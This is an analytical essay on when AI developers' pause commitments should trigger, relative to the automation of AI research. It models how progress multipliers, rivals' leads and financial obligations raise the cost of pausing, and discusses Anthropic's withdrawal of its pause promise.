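# Setting AI Pause Commitments to Take Effect Before AI Research Is Automated

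## What a pause commitment is and why its timing matters

A pause commitment is a promise by an AI developer to stop or delay specified work if a stated condition, called the trigger, is met. Most come from frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The commitments usually appear in a safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities call for which precautions. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Most of these frameworks remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of them into law.

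The timing of a pause commitment matters because AI has begun to do AI research. A company that promises to pause at some dangerous level of capability may reach that level just when it has the most to lose by pausing, and then break its promise. If that is right, the commitment should take effect sooner, at early signs that AI is taking over the research.

### If-then commitments

In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy think tank, Holden Karnofsky describes pause commitments as if-then commitments. If a model has capability X, the developer must have precautions Y in place, and it will delay release or further development until those precautions are ready.

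Karnofsky gives the example of a model that could coach a malicious amateur, someone with perhaps $50,000 and six months but no relevant expertise, until that person had a substantial chance (he suggests more than 10%) of building and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon. The developer would have to ensure that determined users reliably fail to get this advice from the model, and make it highly unlikely that terrorists could steal its weights, the learned numbers that anyone with a copy could use to run it. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model or even store it. Karnofsky notes that in practice this probably means pausing development once warning signs appear.

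The conditional form is politically attractive because people can sign whether they expect such a model next year or never. A sceptic who signs expects to pay for some testing and little else, so a signature is weak evidence of what the company would do if the condition were met.

Karnofsky does deal with timing briefly. The tests that developers run are mostly easier than the real task, so a developer can leave a "buffer" by acting when tests suggest that the capability is near, before it is plainly there. This leaves a margin before the danger, but Karnofsky doesn't consider how much would be lost by pausing at that point, and the argument for early triggers starts from that omission.

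Karnofsky worked on the idea of pause commitments in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and the first companies published policies of this kind late that year. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed a collective version in which a developer would pause certain research when its model failed a set of tests for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would learn of the failure and pause related work too. The companies mostly adopted promises about their own conduct instead. Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities in the long run. He also allowed for escape clauses, which let a developer stop complying if a rival outside the arrangement is close to building a more capable model.

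### Research automation

Research automation means AI systems doing some or all of the work of AI researchers and engineers. Unlike automation in accounting, it feeds back into itself, because AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more. This feedback is called recursive self-improvement. Some writers, including Marina Favaro and Jack Clark in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), reserve the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Favaro and Clark wrote that "we are not there yet". The wider sense suits questions of timing better, since a pause could require large sacrifices well before humans stop taking part in the research.

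It is an open question how strongly the loop compounds. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces better systems that enlarge it further. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. Several things could slow the loop. Easy discoveries run out, and some tasks may be hard to automate. Experiments need compute (the chips that run them) and training needs data, and both may grow too slowly. Some processes also take time, such as training runs of three months or more. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and mixed, but think it is consistent with a radical acceleration.

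AI research is already partly automated. Staff at leading companies delegate core research tasks to teams of AI systems, and Anthropic estimates that AI completed 26% of its research and development work under only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. It is less clear whether this has sped up AI progress. In August, Tim Fist and Saif Khan (2026) of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found that Anthropic's own data put its latest models on a steeper trend, while an independent index from the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speedup. A trigger written at the end of 2026 is therefore too late to cause a pause before automation begins, but it may still be early enough to cause one before automation has changed the pace of progress very much.

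### Three dates

People arguing about the timing of a pause tend to confuse three dates: when the developer makes the promise, when the trigger fires, and when the pause must still be in force. Say a company publishes its promise in January 2027. In March 2028 one of its models crosses the threshold, and the missing safeguards aren't ready until December. The company has to be willing to promise in 2027, to stop in March 2028, and then to stay stopped for nine months while its rivals carry on. It loses almost nothing by promising, but when it stops it has to accept the losses it expects from a pause, and those may grow with every month if its rivals are speeding up.

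There is a good case for making the promise early, whatever its trigger. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan's (2026) economic model of rules for slowing AI, the regulator commits to a rule before anyone knows how productive safety research will be. But a promise made early can still take effect very late. For example, a company can commit today to stop at a capability level that it will reach only when AI does most of its research. In Gan's model, a pause that starts late cannot repair an earlier breach of the risk limit.

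The end of the pause gets less attention than its start, though Favaro and Clark insist that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader and a follower in AI development, and finds that the leader can pause alone for at most about 12 months before the follower overtakes. This limit barely changes when the period of AI-driven acceleration at full speed lasts 36 months instead of 18, but that stability is less informative than it looks, because the model assumes from the outset that the follower takes 12 months to catch up. Still, the difficulty it formalises is real, since an early trigger may make it easy to stop but does not by itself make it easy to stay stopped once a rival has drawn level.

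### The argument in four premises

No single author seems to be behind the case for earlier triggers, but Michael Dickens comes closest in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (2026). He responds to people who would delay a pause until AI can do most jobs as well as skilled humans. He argues that such AI will be so valuable that industry lobbyists will fight any pause. He also argues that AI clever enough to speed up safety research will speed up the rest of AI research too, probably by more, because gains in capability are easier to measure.

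Dickens writes about pauses in general and does not discuss the triggers in company frameworks. Drawing advice about those triggers from his essay requires four premises, which other writers support separately.

| Premise | Section that tests it |
|---|---|
| Research automation sharply raises the cost of pausing. | Estimating what a pause costs before and after AI speeds up research |
| Developers weigh that cost when a promise falls due. | Judging whether a developer would honour a late trigger |
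| Most triggers fire after the cost has risen. | Finding where current safety frameworks place their triggers |
| Developers would honour an earlier trigger more often. | Making the commitment hold as the cost of pausing rises, with a verdict in What the evidence supports on early and late triggers |

It follows fairly directly from the feedback loop that automation increases how much a company gives up by pausing. The company loses the progress it would have made, and if AI has multiplied its pace, it loses more each month. Chan and colleagues add that automating research would bring a major competitive edge. But the claim that the loss increases sharply needs numbers to support it, because the frictions in the loop could keep the increase modest, and what a company loses against a rival also depends on how fast the rival is moving.

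Many people say that developers weigh what they could lose by pausing. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) warns that a company that pauses alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier. It also points to the money behind the companies, citing an estimate by The Information that Anthropic's compute agreements over the eleven months to August 2026 came to as much as $517 billion. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter describing intense competitive pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone (reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 2026). Favaro and Clark write that whoever continues while others pause could take the lead, and that they expect Anthropic would pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

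Much of this evidence comes from people and companies with a stake in the question. Employees who want government help have a reason to stress that no company can stop alone, and so does a company that would rather not stop. An escape clause is better evidence, because a company that writes one has said in advance that it may drop the promise because of a rival's position. Anthropic has since removed its promise to pause. The premise would fail if something, such as a law with real penalties, made companies keep these promises whatever the consequences.

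Older frameworks suggest that developers set the trigger for a pause late. In the version of OpenAI's framework that Karnofsky described in 2024, OpenAI would not release a model that still rated "high" for risk after precautions, but it would halt further development only at the higher rating of "critical". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of 12 developers, found a more basic problem, which is that most had no clear, binding commitment to halt development if their safeguards fell short. The four best scored 50% on that criterion, and eight of the twelve scored 25% or less. Setting triggers earlier will not fix the lack of a commitment.

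The claim that developers would honour an earlier trigger more often has the least support. They would have less to give up when the time came to pause, which ought to help. But the danger is also harder to see at that stage, and a board that must give up revenue over a risk nobody has yet observed may find reasons to move the trigger. Dickens doubts that developers can rationally weigh a certain loss from pausing against an uncertain catastrophe from continuing. That doubt applies to early triggers too, perhaps more strongly.

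Dickens also offers an argument against his own case. The public already dislikes AI, and if AI starts taking people's jobs, the political will to pause may grow more than the economic temptation to continue, as he hopes it will. But much depends on which work is automated first. Chan and colleagues think companies may well automate AI research before most other work, in which case the economic cost of pausing would rise before most voters had lost anything.

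One can accept all four premises and still want the pause to come late. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that slowing down matters most late in the acceleration, when haste is most dangerous and smarter AI systems can help with safety work. Gan likewise allows for safety research becoming more productive over time, though waiting for this leaves the earlier dangers uncovered. Roughly, the value of a trigger is the chance that the developer honours it multiplied by the good the pause then does. If a month of pausing late does as much good as two months early, an early trigger for a pause of the same length is more valuable only if developers are more than twice as likely to honour it. The AI Futures Project can reasonably prefer late slowing partly because its proposals have the government impose the limits and outside auditors check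 them, whereas a voluntary promise has no such backing.

### The progress multiplier, early triggers and late triggers

To say whether a trigger is early or late, we need a measure of how much automation has changed the pace of AI progress. The progress multiplier is the number of months of progress, at the pace before automation, made in one calendar month. The idea comes from *Takeoff Forecast*, where Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) ask how many weeks of research without AI's help would equal one week with it. If the answer is five, the multiplier is 5. METR (2025) gives the example of a multiplier of 3, at which progress that once took a year takes four months.

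Kokotajlo and Lifland count only software progress, meaning better algorithms and data, and hold computing power fixed. METR's measure also includes growth in computing power, so the two measures can give different numbers for the same month. Suppose software accounts for a share *s* of ordinary progress, and AI multiplies the speed of that part by *k* while the rest is unchanged. The overall multiplier is then *sk* + (1 − *s*). For example, if *s* is one half and *k* is 5, the overall multiplier is 3.

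The multiplier is also much smaller than the speedup on any single task. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine an AI that makes the coding part of research roughly 100 times faster, and they estimate that algorithmic progress overall would be only about 5 times faster, because experiments still take time to run and people still have to discuss the results and decide what to try next. Both forecasters acknowledge that these figures rest heavily on intuitive judgement. But the mechanism is sound, and it explains how AI can write most of a company's code without much visible change in the company's pace of progress.

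An early trigger is meant to fire before research automation has raised the multiplier much. A late trigger fires only once the multiplier has risen or a dangerous capability is present. Karnofsky's weapons example is a late trigger. Adding a buffer would make it fire before the weapons capability arrives, but the multiplier may already have risen a lot by then. Fist and Khan would set thresholds on automated AI research itself. Whether this kind of trigger is early or late depends on the threshold. One that corresponds to a multiplier of 1.2 would be early, and one that corresponds to 5 would be late.

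## Estimating what a pause costs before and after AI speeds up research

Suppose two developers have equally good models, and one stops work for three months while the other carries on. When the first starts again, its models are where its rival's were three months earlier. This delay is the calendar lag. But customers compare the models available on a given day, so the rival's lead depends on how much progress it made during the pause. The capability gap measures that lead in months of progress at the pace before automation. The two numbers are the same if AI contributes nothing to the research, but the capability gap is larger than the calendar lag if AI speeds the research up.

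### A three-month pause in numbers

Let *m* be the rival's progress multiplier when the pause begins, and suppose it doubles every *D* months. After *t* months the rival's pace is *m* × 2^(*t*/*D*). Adding up that pace over a pause of *T* months gives the capability gap *G*:

*G* = *m* × (*D* / ln 2) × (2^(*T*/*D*) − 1)

Here ln 2 is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693. The formula assumes that the pauser makes no progress and that the rival doesn't slow down. A pause that stopped only the largest training runs would open a smaller gap.

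If *m* doubles every six months, a three-month pause leaves a gap of about 3.6 months of progress at the old pace when *m* starts at 1, and 14.3 months when it starts at 4. The results are similar under the cruder assumption that the multiplier jumps from 1 to 4 and stays there. The gap is then 3 months for a pause before the jump and 12 months for a pause after it.

| Rival's pace during the pause | Multiplier at the start | Capability gap after three months | Calendar lag |
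|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 3.0 months | 3 months |
| Constant, after a sudden jump | 4 | 12.0 months | 3 months |
| Doubling every six months | 1 | 3.6 months | 3 months |
| Doubling every six months | 4 | 14.3 months | 3 months |

The gap that a short pause opens with a rival depends mostly on how high the multiplier already is, and its growth during the pause adds little. That growth matters more in a long pause. If the rival's pace doubles every six months, a year's pause that begins at a multiplier of 1 opens a gap of 26 months, compared with 14.3 months for a three-month pause that begins at a multiplier of 4. An early trigger that leads to a long pause can therefore open a larger gap than a late one that leads to a short pause.

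The calendar lag is three months in every row, so a developer that cared only about the lag would have no reason to prefer an early pause. Whether it should prefer one depends on which of the two measures it should care about.

A company that sells access to its models has good reason to watch the gap, because its customers choose between products available in the same week. They won't pick the weaker one because it would have been the best in the world three months ago. The lag matters more to a developer that wants to reach a particular milestone first, such as the first AI that could replace its whole research staff, and it also indicates roughly how long the developer will need to recover. The gap can overstate the loss, since a customer whose work last year's model already did well enough gains little from fourteen months of progress at the old pace. But for companies that depend on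 selling the best model, the gap is probably the better guide to how tempting it will be to continue development instead of pausing.

### When a lead compounds

What happens after the pause depends on what determines a developer's pace. If each developer's own models do its research and so set its pace, the pauser resumes at the pace it had when it stopped and follows the same curve as its rival, three months late. It stays three months behind, but the gap in progress doubles every six months along with the rival's pace, growing from 3.6 months of progress at the end of the pause to 14.3 a year later.

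If everyone can buy or copy research tools of about the same quality, the whole field works at the same pace. The pauser then resumes at the rival's current speed, and the gap stays at 3.6 months of progress. The lag in calendar time shrinks to about three weeks within a year, because by then either developer can make that much progress in three weeks.

If leads compound, triggering a pause early does not reduce how far behind it leaves a developer. Suppose one developer pauses for three months now, when *m* is 1, and another pauses for three months a year from now, when *m* is 4. Fifteen months from now, both are three months behind the rival, which amounts to 14.3 months of progress at today's pace. The early pauser has the same gap as the late one and has been behind the rival for a year longer. If the whole field speeds up together instead, the early pauser is 3.6 months of progress behind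 and the late one 14.3.

An early pause therefore sets a developer back less than a late one only to the extent that leads do not compound. If leads compound fully, a developer that looked far enough ahead would expect to lose about as much from an early pause as from a late one. The early pause could still be easier to accept, because the acceleration might stall before the gap grows, and because a board may give more weight to a loss it can already see than to one it must forecast.

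Chan and colleagues offer the most explicit model of how strongly leads compound when AI does all the research. In their model, the growth rate of software quality *A* is proportional to research labour raised to the power λ, but *A* becomes harder to improve as the easy ideas run out, at a rate set by β. Because AI does all the research, labour grows in proportion to *A*, which makes the growth rate of *A* proportional to *A*^(λ − β). As *A* improves, its growth rate therefore rises if the ratio *r* = λ/β is above 1 and falls if it is below 1.

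The central estimates of *r*, based on historical data from three subfields of AI research, range from 1.2 to 1.9. With the average values (λ = 1.40, β = 1.01), each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, the pace of progress rises tenfold in about a year and a half. A three-month pause creates a gap of about 3.3 months if it begins at the start of the process, and 21 months if it begins once the pace has quadrupled. The gap grows more steeply than in the simple formula because each doubling of the pace takes half as long as the last.

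These numbers are uncertain. For two of the three subfields, the 90% range for *r* includes values below 1, at which the acceleration would die out. The data also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from more chips, in which case the true *r* would be lower. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, which could make it higher. The calculation also ignores shortages of compute and data. Chan and colleagues report that software alone cannot produce an explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow, but nobody knows yet whether they do.

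In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates that even doubling the pace of AI progress through better algorithms alone would require research labour to speed up something like tenfold. She treats overall progress as the product of better algorithms and larger training runs, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, research labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. She raises the figure to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

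If algorithms supply half of ordinary progress, quadrupling the overall pace means improving them seven times as fast, which takes about 49 times the labour before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find. That much labour may become available, since Chan and colleagues estimate that a single frontier developer's compute could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers once AI reaches expert level. But Cotra warns that a tenfold speedup means each researcher living through ten days in one, which is worth far more than ten researchers working side by side.

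Copying also limits how far a lead can compound. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by four months. If that gap holds while AI speeds up research, a developer that resumes after a long pause could start from roughly the level of the open models. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, think China could probably steal the training recipe for an AI that surpasses the best human researchers, and perhaps the model itself. Such theft would erode the lead of whoever carried on while others paused. It would also give a leader another reason to fear pausing, because the thief could continue development during the pause.

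OpenAI evidently expects its position to depend on automated research. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes that the company steers its research toward recursive self-improvement because it believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". Because he is explaining his own company's strategy, this is better evidence of what OpenAI believes than of what actually keeps a company in the lead. But OpenAI's beliefs determine how much it would expect to lose from a pause, and a promise to stop automating research would require it to give up what it thinks keeps it at the frontier.

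The same essay contains a reason to expect less compounding. Pachocki observes that meaningful algorithmic progress tends to go with access to compute, and a company that pauses keeps its data centres. He also says greatly accelerating the research may not be the right thing for the field to do collectively, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns become common.

### Leaders and followers

In the model so far, the two developers start level. Suppose instead that one has a six-month lead, and that each developer's pace depends on its own AI models and doubles every six months. The follower then starts with a multiplier of 1 and the leader with a multiplier of 2, and the initial gap between them is 8.7 months of progress at the old pace.

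If the leader pauses for three months, the follower advances 3.6 months and the leader is still 5.1 months ahead. If the follower pauses instead, the leader advances 7.2 months and the gap grows to 15.8 months. The follower loses twice as much ground from the same pause because its rival advances faster. It may also fall behind companies it was ahead of.

Automation does not shorten the pause a leader can take before losing first place. With a six-month calendar lead, the leader can stop for up to six months whether the follower's multiplier is 1 or 4, as long as the follower has to follow the same curve. This is why the limit on a solo pause in *Agreements Have a Clock* hardly changed when the acceleration lasted longer. A leader that cares mainly about rank can therefore treat its calendar lead as the maximum length of its pause.

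A leading company may not know how long it can pause without losing its lead. Developers keep unreleased models that are stronger than the ones they sell, so a company that appears six months ahead based on public models may be only two months ahead, or behind. Leaders may also have more revenue to lose, if customers will pay a premium only for the best model. Some followers would lose less from pausing than the arithmetic implies. A follower that relies on copying the leader makes little progress while the leader is paused, with nothing new to copy, and it can resume from the best copied model after its own pause.

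The developers most likely to lose little by pausing are therefore a leader with a long, visible lead and a distant follower that mostly imitates others. A close second loses the most. Several companies at the frontier think they are within a few months of one another, so most companies there are probably close seconds or fear that they are.

### How far the multiplier has risen

The best evidence on the current multiplier concerns one company, Anthropic, where METR staff worked from August to October 2026, interviewing employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's judgement that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate is based on an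 index of benchmark scores, on which Anthropic's scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable choices of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One explanation is that the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

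Part of the acceleration comes from causes other than AI doing research, so a steeper trend does not by itself show that automation has begun to speed up progress. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speedup and thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. In an earlier case of acceleration, Epoch AI found that models trained to reason step by step improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models on three of its four measures, and linked the change to new training methods and more computing power when the models are used.

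The public cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Anthropic's public account was more cautious. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in August the company described AI's effect on its research as significant but "not yet by a factor of 2", while METR calculated from the private version of the same document that one leading indicator implied 1.97.

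Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project convert METR's estimate into an AI-driven multiplier of 1.7. This is close to the 1.72 that results from keeping 80% of the 1.9 figure's excess over 1. Strictly, the multiplier measures how much Anthropic's rivals would lose by pausing. How much Anthropic itself would lose depends on the pace at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which METR's assessment did not cover.

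Dating the rise is harder than measuring it. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post from the spring of 2026, put the speedup in research engineering at about 1.4 times at the start of the year and 1.6 when it was written. Engineering is only part of research, so the effect on overall progress would have been much smaller. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In one version of their forecast, Lifland and colleagues assume a multiplier of 1.2 in May. If that is about right, most of the rise happened between spring and autumn.

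The multiplier's rise from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November implies that it doubles about every 12 months. At that rate, a three-month pause beginning now opens a gap of 5.6 months, compared with 3.3 months if it had begun when the multiplier was 1. But two data points can't determine the shape of the growth curve. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) extrapolated the speedup in coding from how fast its excess over 1 was doubling. Applied to the multiplier, whose excess over 1 rose from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, that method implies that the excess doubles every 3.3 months.

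| | Multiplier itself doubles every 12 months | Excess over 1 doubles every 3.3 months |
|---|---|---|
| Gap from a three-month pause starting in November 2026 | 5.6 months | 5.9 months |
| Gap from a three-month pause starting in November 2027 | 11 months | 39 months |
| Date at which the multiplier reaches 4 | February 2028 | June 2027 |

The two curves are nearly indistinguishable today but differ by a factor of more than three within a year. Anyone who sets a trigger now has to choose between them with very little evidence, and even the 1.2 for May is an assumption.

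The AI Futures Project's own forecast is closer to the fast curve. All the forecasters in its November update expect that, without a deliberate slowdown, 2027 will probably bring an AI researcher that a company would rather fire its human researchers than give up. They put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Some of their simpler methods give dates as late as mid-2028. They published quickly and acknowledge that the modelling may contain errors.

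The forecasters' change of mind shows that a developer that had used the best public forecasts to place an early trigger would have placed it too late. In August they reported that their timelines had become only slightly shorter, and even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of a multiplier as high as 1.7 by November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

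The later forecasts, however, add little independent support. Cotra and the AI Futures Project both relied heavily on the same METR assessment, so an error in it would affect both. Mowshowitz also points out that scores from publicly released models alone fit a single step up at Anthropic's Mythos model, with no change in slope since. The trend looks steadily faster only when unreleased models are included. If the rise was a single step, the cost of pausing went up once and may stay about where it is, as in the constant rows of the first table.

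OpenAI's account of its own research gives some reason to expect slower compounding. The company said that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and that high-level planning is only a minimal share of the work that researchers hand to AI (Fortune, September 2026). Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

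This is consistent with METR's finding. A company could double its research pace while people choose the direction and AI does much of the remaining work. It would probably struggle to reach a multiplier of 10 that way, because people would still have to judge which ideas were worth pursuing.

The cost of a pause can rise before that bottleneck disappears. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the report for overlooking the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before full automation. METR estimated that this had happened at Anthropic by October. Chan and colleagues start their year and a half at full automation, so a developer that waited until then to estimate the cost would start from a multiplier already well above 1.

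### Contracts and stock listings

Some of the cost of pausing depends little on the multiplier. *Who Can Say No?* argues that investors are betting on speed and will not let the companies slow down. Its main evidence is Anthropic's compute agreements of up to $517 billion, which include multi-year commitments.

If such contracts require the company to pay whether or not it trains new models, the payments are not a cost of pausing. For illustration, $517 billion spread evenly over ten years is about $13 billion a quarter, due in either case. But a pause puts at risk the revenue the company was counting on to make these payments. A company with few fixed obligations can recover from losing a quarter's growth, while one that has promised payments on the assumption of rapid growth may run short of cash, and its lenders and suppliers know it. This risk is reduced because existing products stay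 on sale during a pause in training, and the company can use idle training chips to serve customers if it has enough demand.

A stock listing adds another kind of pressure against pausing, because the share price would show the cost on the day a pause was announced, and employees who hold shares would lose money directly. According to Cotra, Anthropic's registration statement said that the company "may imminently meet" its own threshold for progress dramatically accelerated by AI. Investors who buy after reading that are presumably paying in part for the acceleration, and a pause would take some of it away.

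To a large extent, financial commitments seem to have made pausing expensive before automation did. Anthropic signed the agreements between late 2025 and August 2026, and the AI Futures Project assumes the multiplier was still only 1.2 in May 2026. Companies need compute to serve a growing number of customers even if AI never does any research. But the effects of finance and automation are hard to separate, because a company that expects automated research to make compute more productive will also buy more of it. *Who Can Say No?* also gives a figure of this kind only for Anthropic.

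A large financial cost weakens the claim that automation sharply raises the cost of pausing. Suppose the financial damage from a three-month pause is as bad for the company as a ten-month capability gap, whenever the pause happens. If the multiplier doubles every six months, the total cost is equivalent to a gap of 13.6 months at a multiplier of 1 and 24.3 months at a multiplier of 4. The total rises by a factor of 1.8, while the capability gap alone rises by a factor of four. The ten-month figure is invented, and nobody has published a real one. But the larger the financial cost is, the smaller the proportion of the total a developer saves by pausing early, and a trigger tied to research automation does not reduce the financial cost.

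## Judging whether a developer would honour a late trigger

When a trigger fires, the developer has to choose between pausing and breaking its word. Suppose it expects to lose *C* by pausing, sees a safety benefit of *B* in the pause, and expects a penalty of *P* if it carries on regardless. It keeps its promise if

*C* ≤ *B* + *P*

The cost *C* covers the capability gap and any financial damage. The penalty *P* covers the consequences of the breach itself, such as fines, resignations and lost trust among customers and governments. The developer makes its own estimates of *B*, *C* and *P* on the day, so *B* may be small if the board doubts the danger, even if a pause would do the world a great deal of good.

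### Time inconsistency

A company can mean a promise when it makes it and break it later without having learned anything new. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) explains how, using the example of a government that doesn't want houses on a flood plain. The government's best plan is to announce that it will never build flood defences there, so that people build elsewhere. But if people build there anyway, the government will prefer paying for defences to letting the houses flood. People can work this out in advance, so they don't believe the announcement. The plan is time-inconsistent, because it includes an action that the government won't want to take later.

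Pause commitments have the same weakness, since much of their benefit to the developer comes early. Researchers who worry about AI feel able to join the company, critics ease off, and legislators see less need to act. By the time the trigger fires, the developer has already had most of these benefits. Pausing would then mainly set it back, and research automation may have made that setback larger.

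Kydland and Prescott wanted rules that are slow and difficult to change. The economist Thomas Schelling had already argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain by limiting their own freedom, because others then believe their promises. For instance, a company benefits from being open to lawsuits, since few people would lend to it if they couldn't sue. Under a purely voluntary safety framework, nobody outside the company has the right to sue if it breaks its commitment, so *P* is mostly damage to its reputation.

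The effect of timing is easiest to see with invented numbers, on a scale that measures how much each thing matters to the board.

| Case | Cost of pausing (*C*) | Perceived benefit (*B*) | Penalty (*P*) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early trigger | 10 | 8 | 5 | Kept: 10 against 13 |
| Late trigger | 40 | 20 | 5 | Broken: 40 against 25 |
| Late trigger, visible danger | 40 | 36 | 5 | Kept: 40 against 41 |

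In both cases where the developer keeps its word, it does so only because of the penalty, since the cost of pausing exceeds the benefit. A penalty of 5 offsets half the early cost of 10 but only an eighth of the late cost of 40. With the same penalty, the developer therefore needs a benefit of 35 to pause late, compared with 5 to pause early.

These results depend on the numbers assumed. If financial damage makes up much of the cost, the total might rise by a factor of only 1.8, as in the earlier calculation with contracts included. The late cost would then be 18, which is below 25, so the developer would keep the late promise too. The developer could also break the early promise, even though keeping it would cost only 10, because a board that has seen no sign of danger might put the benefit at 4 instead of 8.

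### When the danger becomes easier to see

One argument for late triggers is that waiting can make a promise easier to keep. A board that had dismissed the danger as speculation may change its mind as models get stronger, tests give clearer results and accidents happen. In the example, *B* has to rise from 20 to 35 for the developer to keep the late promise, and a serious accident could well raise it that much. An accident would probably raise the penalty too, because legislators and customers would be paying attention. A late trigger also lets a developer avoid an unnecessary pause if the evidence turns out to be reassuring.

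I think this is a good objection, but it depends on an accident that happens to be bad enough to persuade the board and mild enough to leave time for a pause. Research automation also shortens the time available, while the board still needs as many weeks as before to investigate a warning and debate what it means. The danger may therefore grow faster than the board can recognize it.

### Staying stopped

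An early trigger creates a different problem, because the developer must keep pausing after its rivals have sped up. Suppose it stops when the rival's multiplier is 1 and needs nine months to finish the missing safeguards, while the rival's pace doubles every six months. The developer falls behind by 1.06 months of progress at the old pace in the first month of the pause, and by 2.67 in the ninth. It can reconsider every month, and the progress it has already lost shouldn't affect the decision, because ending the pause won't recover it.

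If the board values each month of pausing as highly as two months of progress, and there is no penalty for ending the pause early, the developer will resume after six months, because it would lose 2.1 months of progress by pausing for a seventh. At the start of the seventh month, completing the remaining three months of the pause would mean losing 7.2 months of progress, while the board values those three months at 6, so a penalty equivalent to about 1.2 months of progress is enough to keep the developer from resuming early.

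But safeguards are often late. If their completion slips from nine months to twelve, and the board learns this at the start of the seventh month, the penalty has to be about 5.3. The required penalty rises steeply because the added months are the ones in which the developer loses the most by pausing. A pause that lasts "until the safeguards are ready" is therefore much harder to sustain than one with a fixed end, even if both begin at the same early trigger.

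The board may also see less benefit in the pause as time passes. A developer that has stopped training stronger models produces less new evidence of how dangerous they are, and if its rivals continue without an accident, its caution will start to look excessive.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of this kind, in September 2023. In it, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. On 24 February 2026 it published a third version without that promise, though it kept the safeguards it already had. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) describes the change and the company's reasons for it.

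The main reason was competition. Anthropic argued that the risk depends on what all frontier developers do. If it stopped while less careful companies continued, it said, they could take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME, in a remark that Semafor repeated, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead."

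This argument concerns *B* as much as *C*. If one developer pauses alone and a more reckless one takes the lead, the pause may do no good, and moving the trigger earlier does little to change that. The argument is also convenient for a company that would lose money by pausing. Safety and profit are then both reasons not to pause, so outsiders can't tell how much each counted.

Anthropic's other reason was that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would have imposed very costly requirements on the company, or even a pause. Because the developer that runs the tests also decides what the results mean, a late trigger can fail without anyone openly breaking a promise.

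Research automation had probably not yet sped Anthropic up much, since the multiplier may still have been only about 1.2 three months later. Anthropic may have anticipated higher costs, but its stated reasons would apply even if AI did no research. It also dropped an early condition along with the later ones, so setting a condition early evidently did not make it safer from revision. That early condition required Anthropic to explain in writing how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher.

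Anthropic withdrew the promise before it fell due, so nobody saw the company refuse to pause. A developer that applies the honouring test to itself in advance will often do the same. If it expects to lose more by pausing than it would gain from the pause and from avoiding the penalty for breaking its promise, it can withdraw early and probably face a smaller penalty than if it waited. We should therefore expect developers to revise many promises in advance and break few when they fall due.

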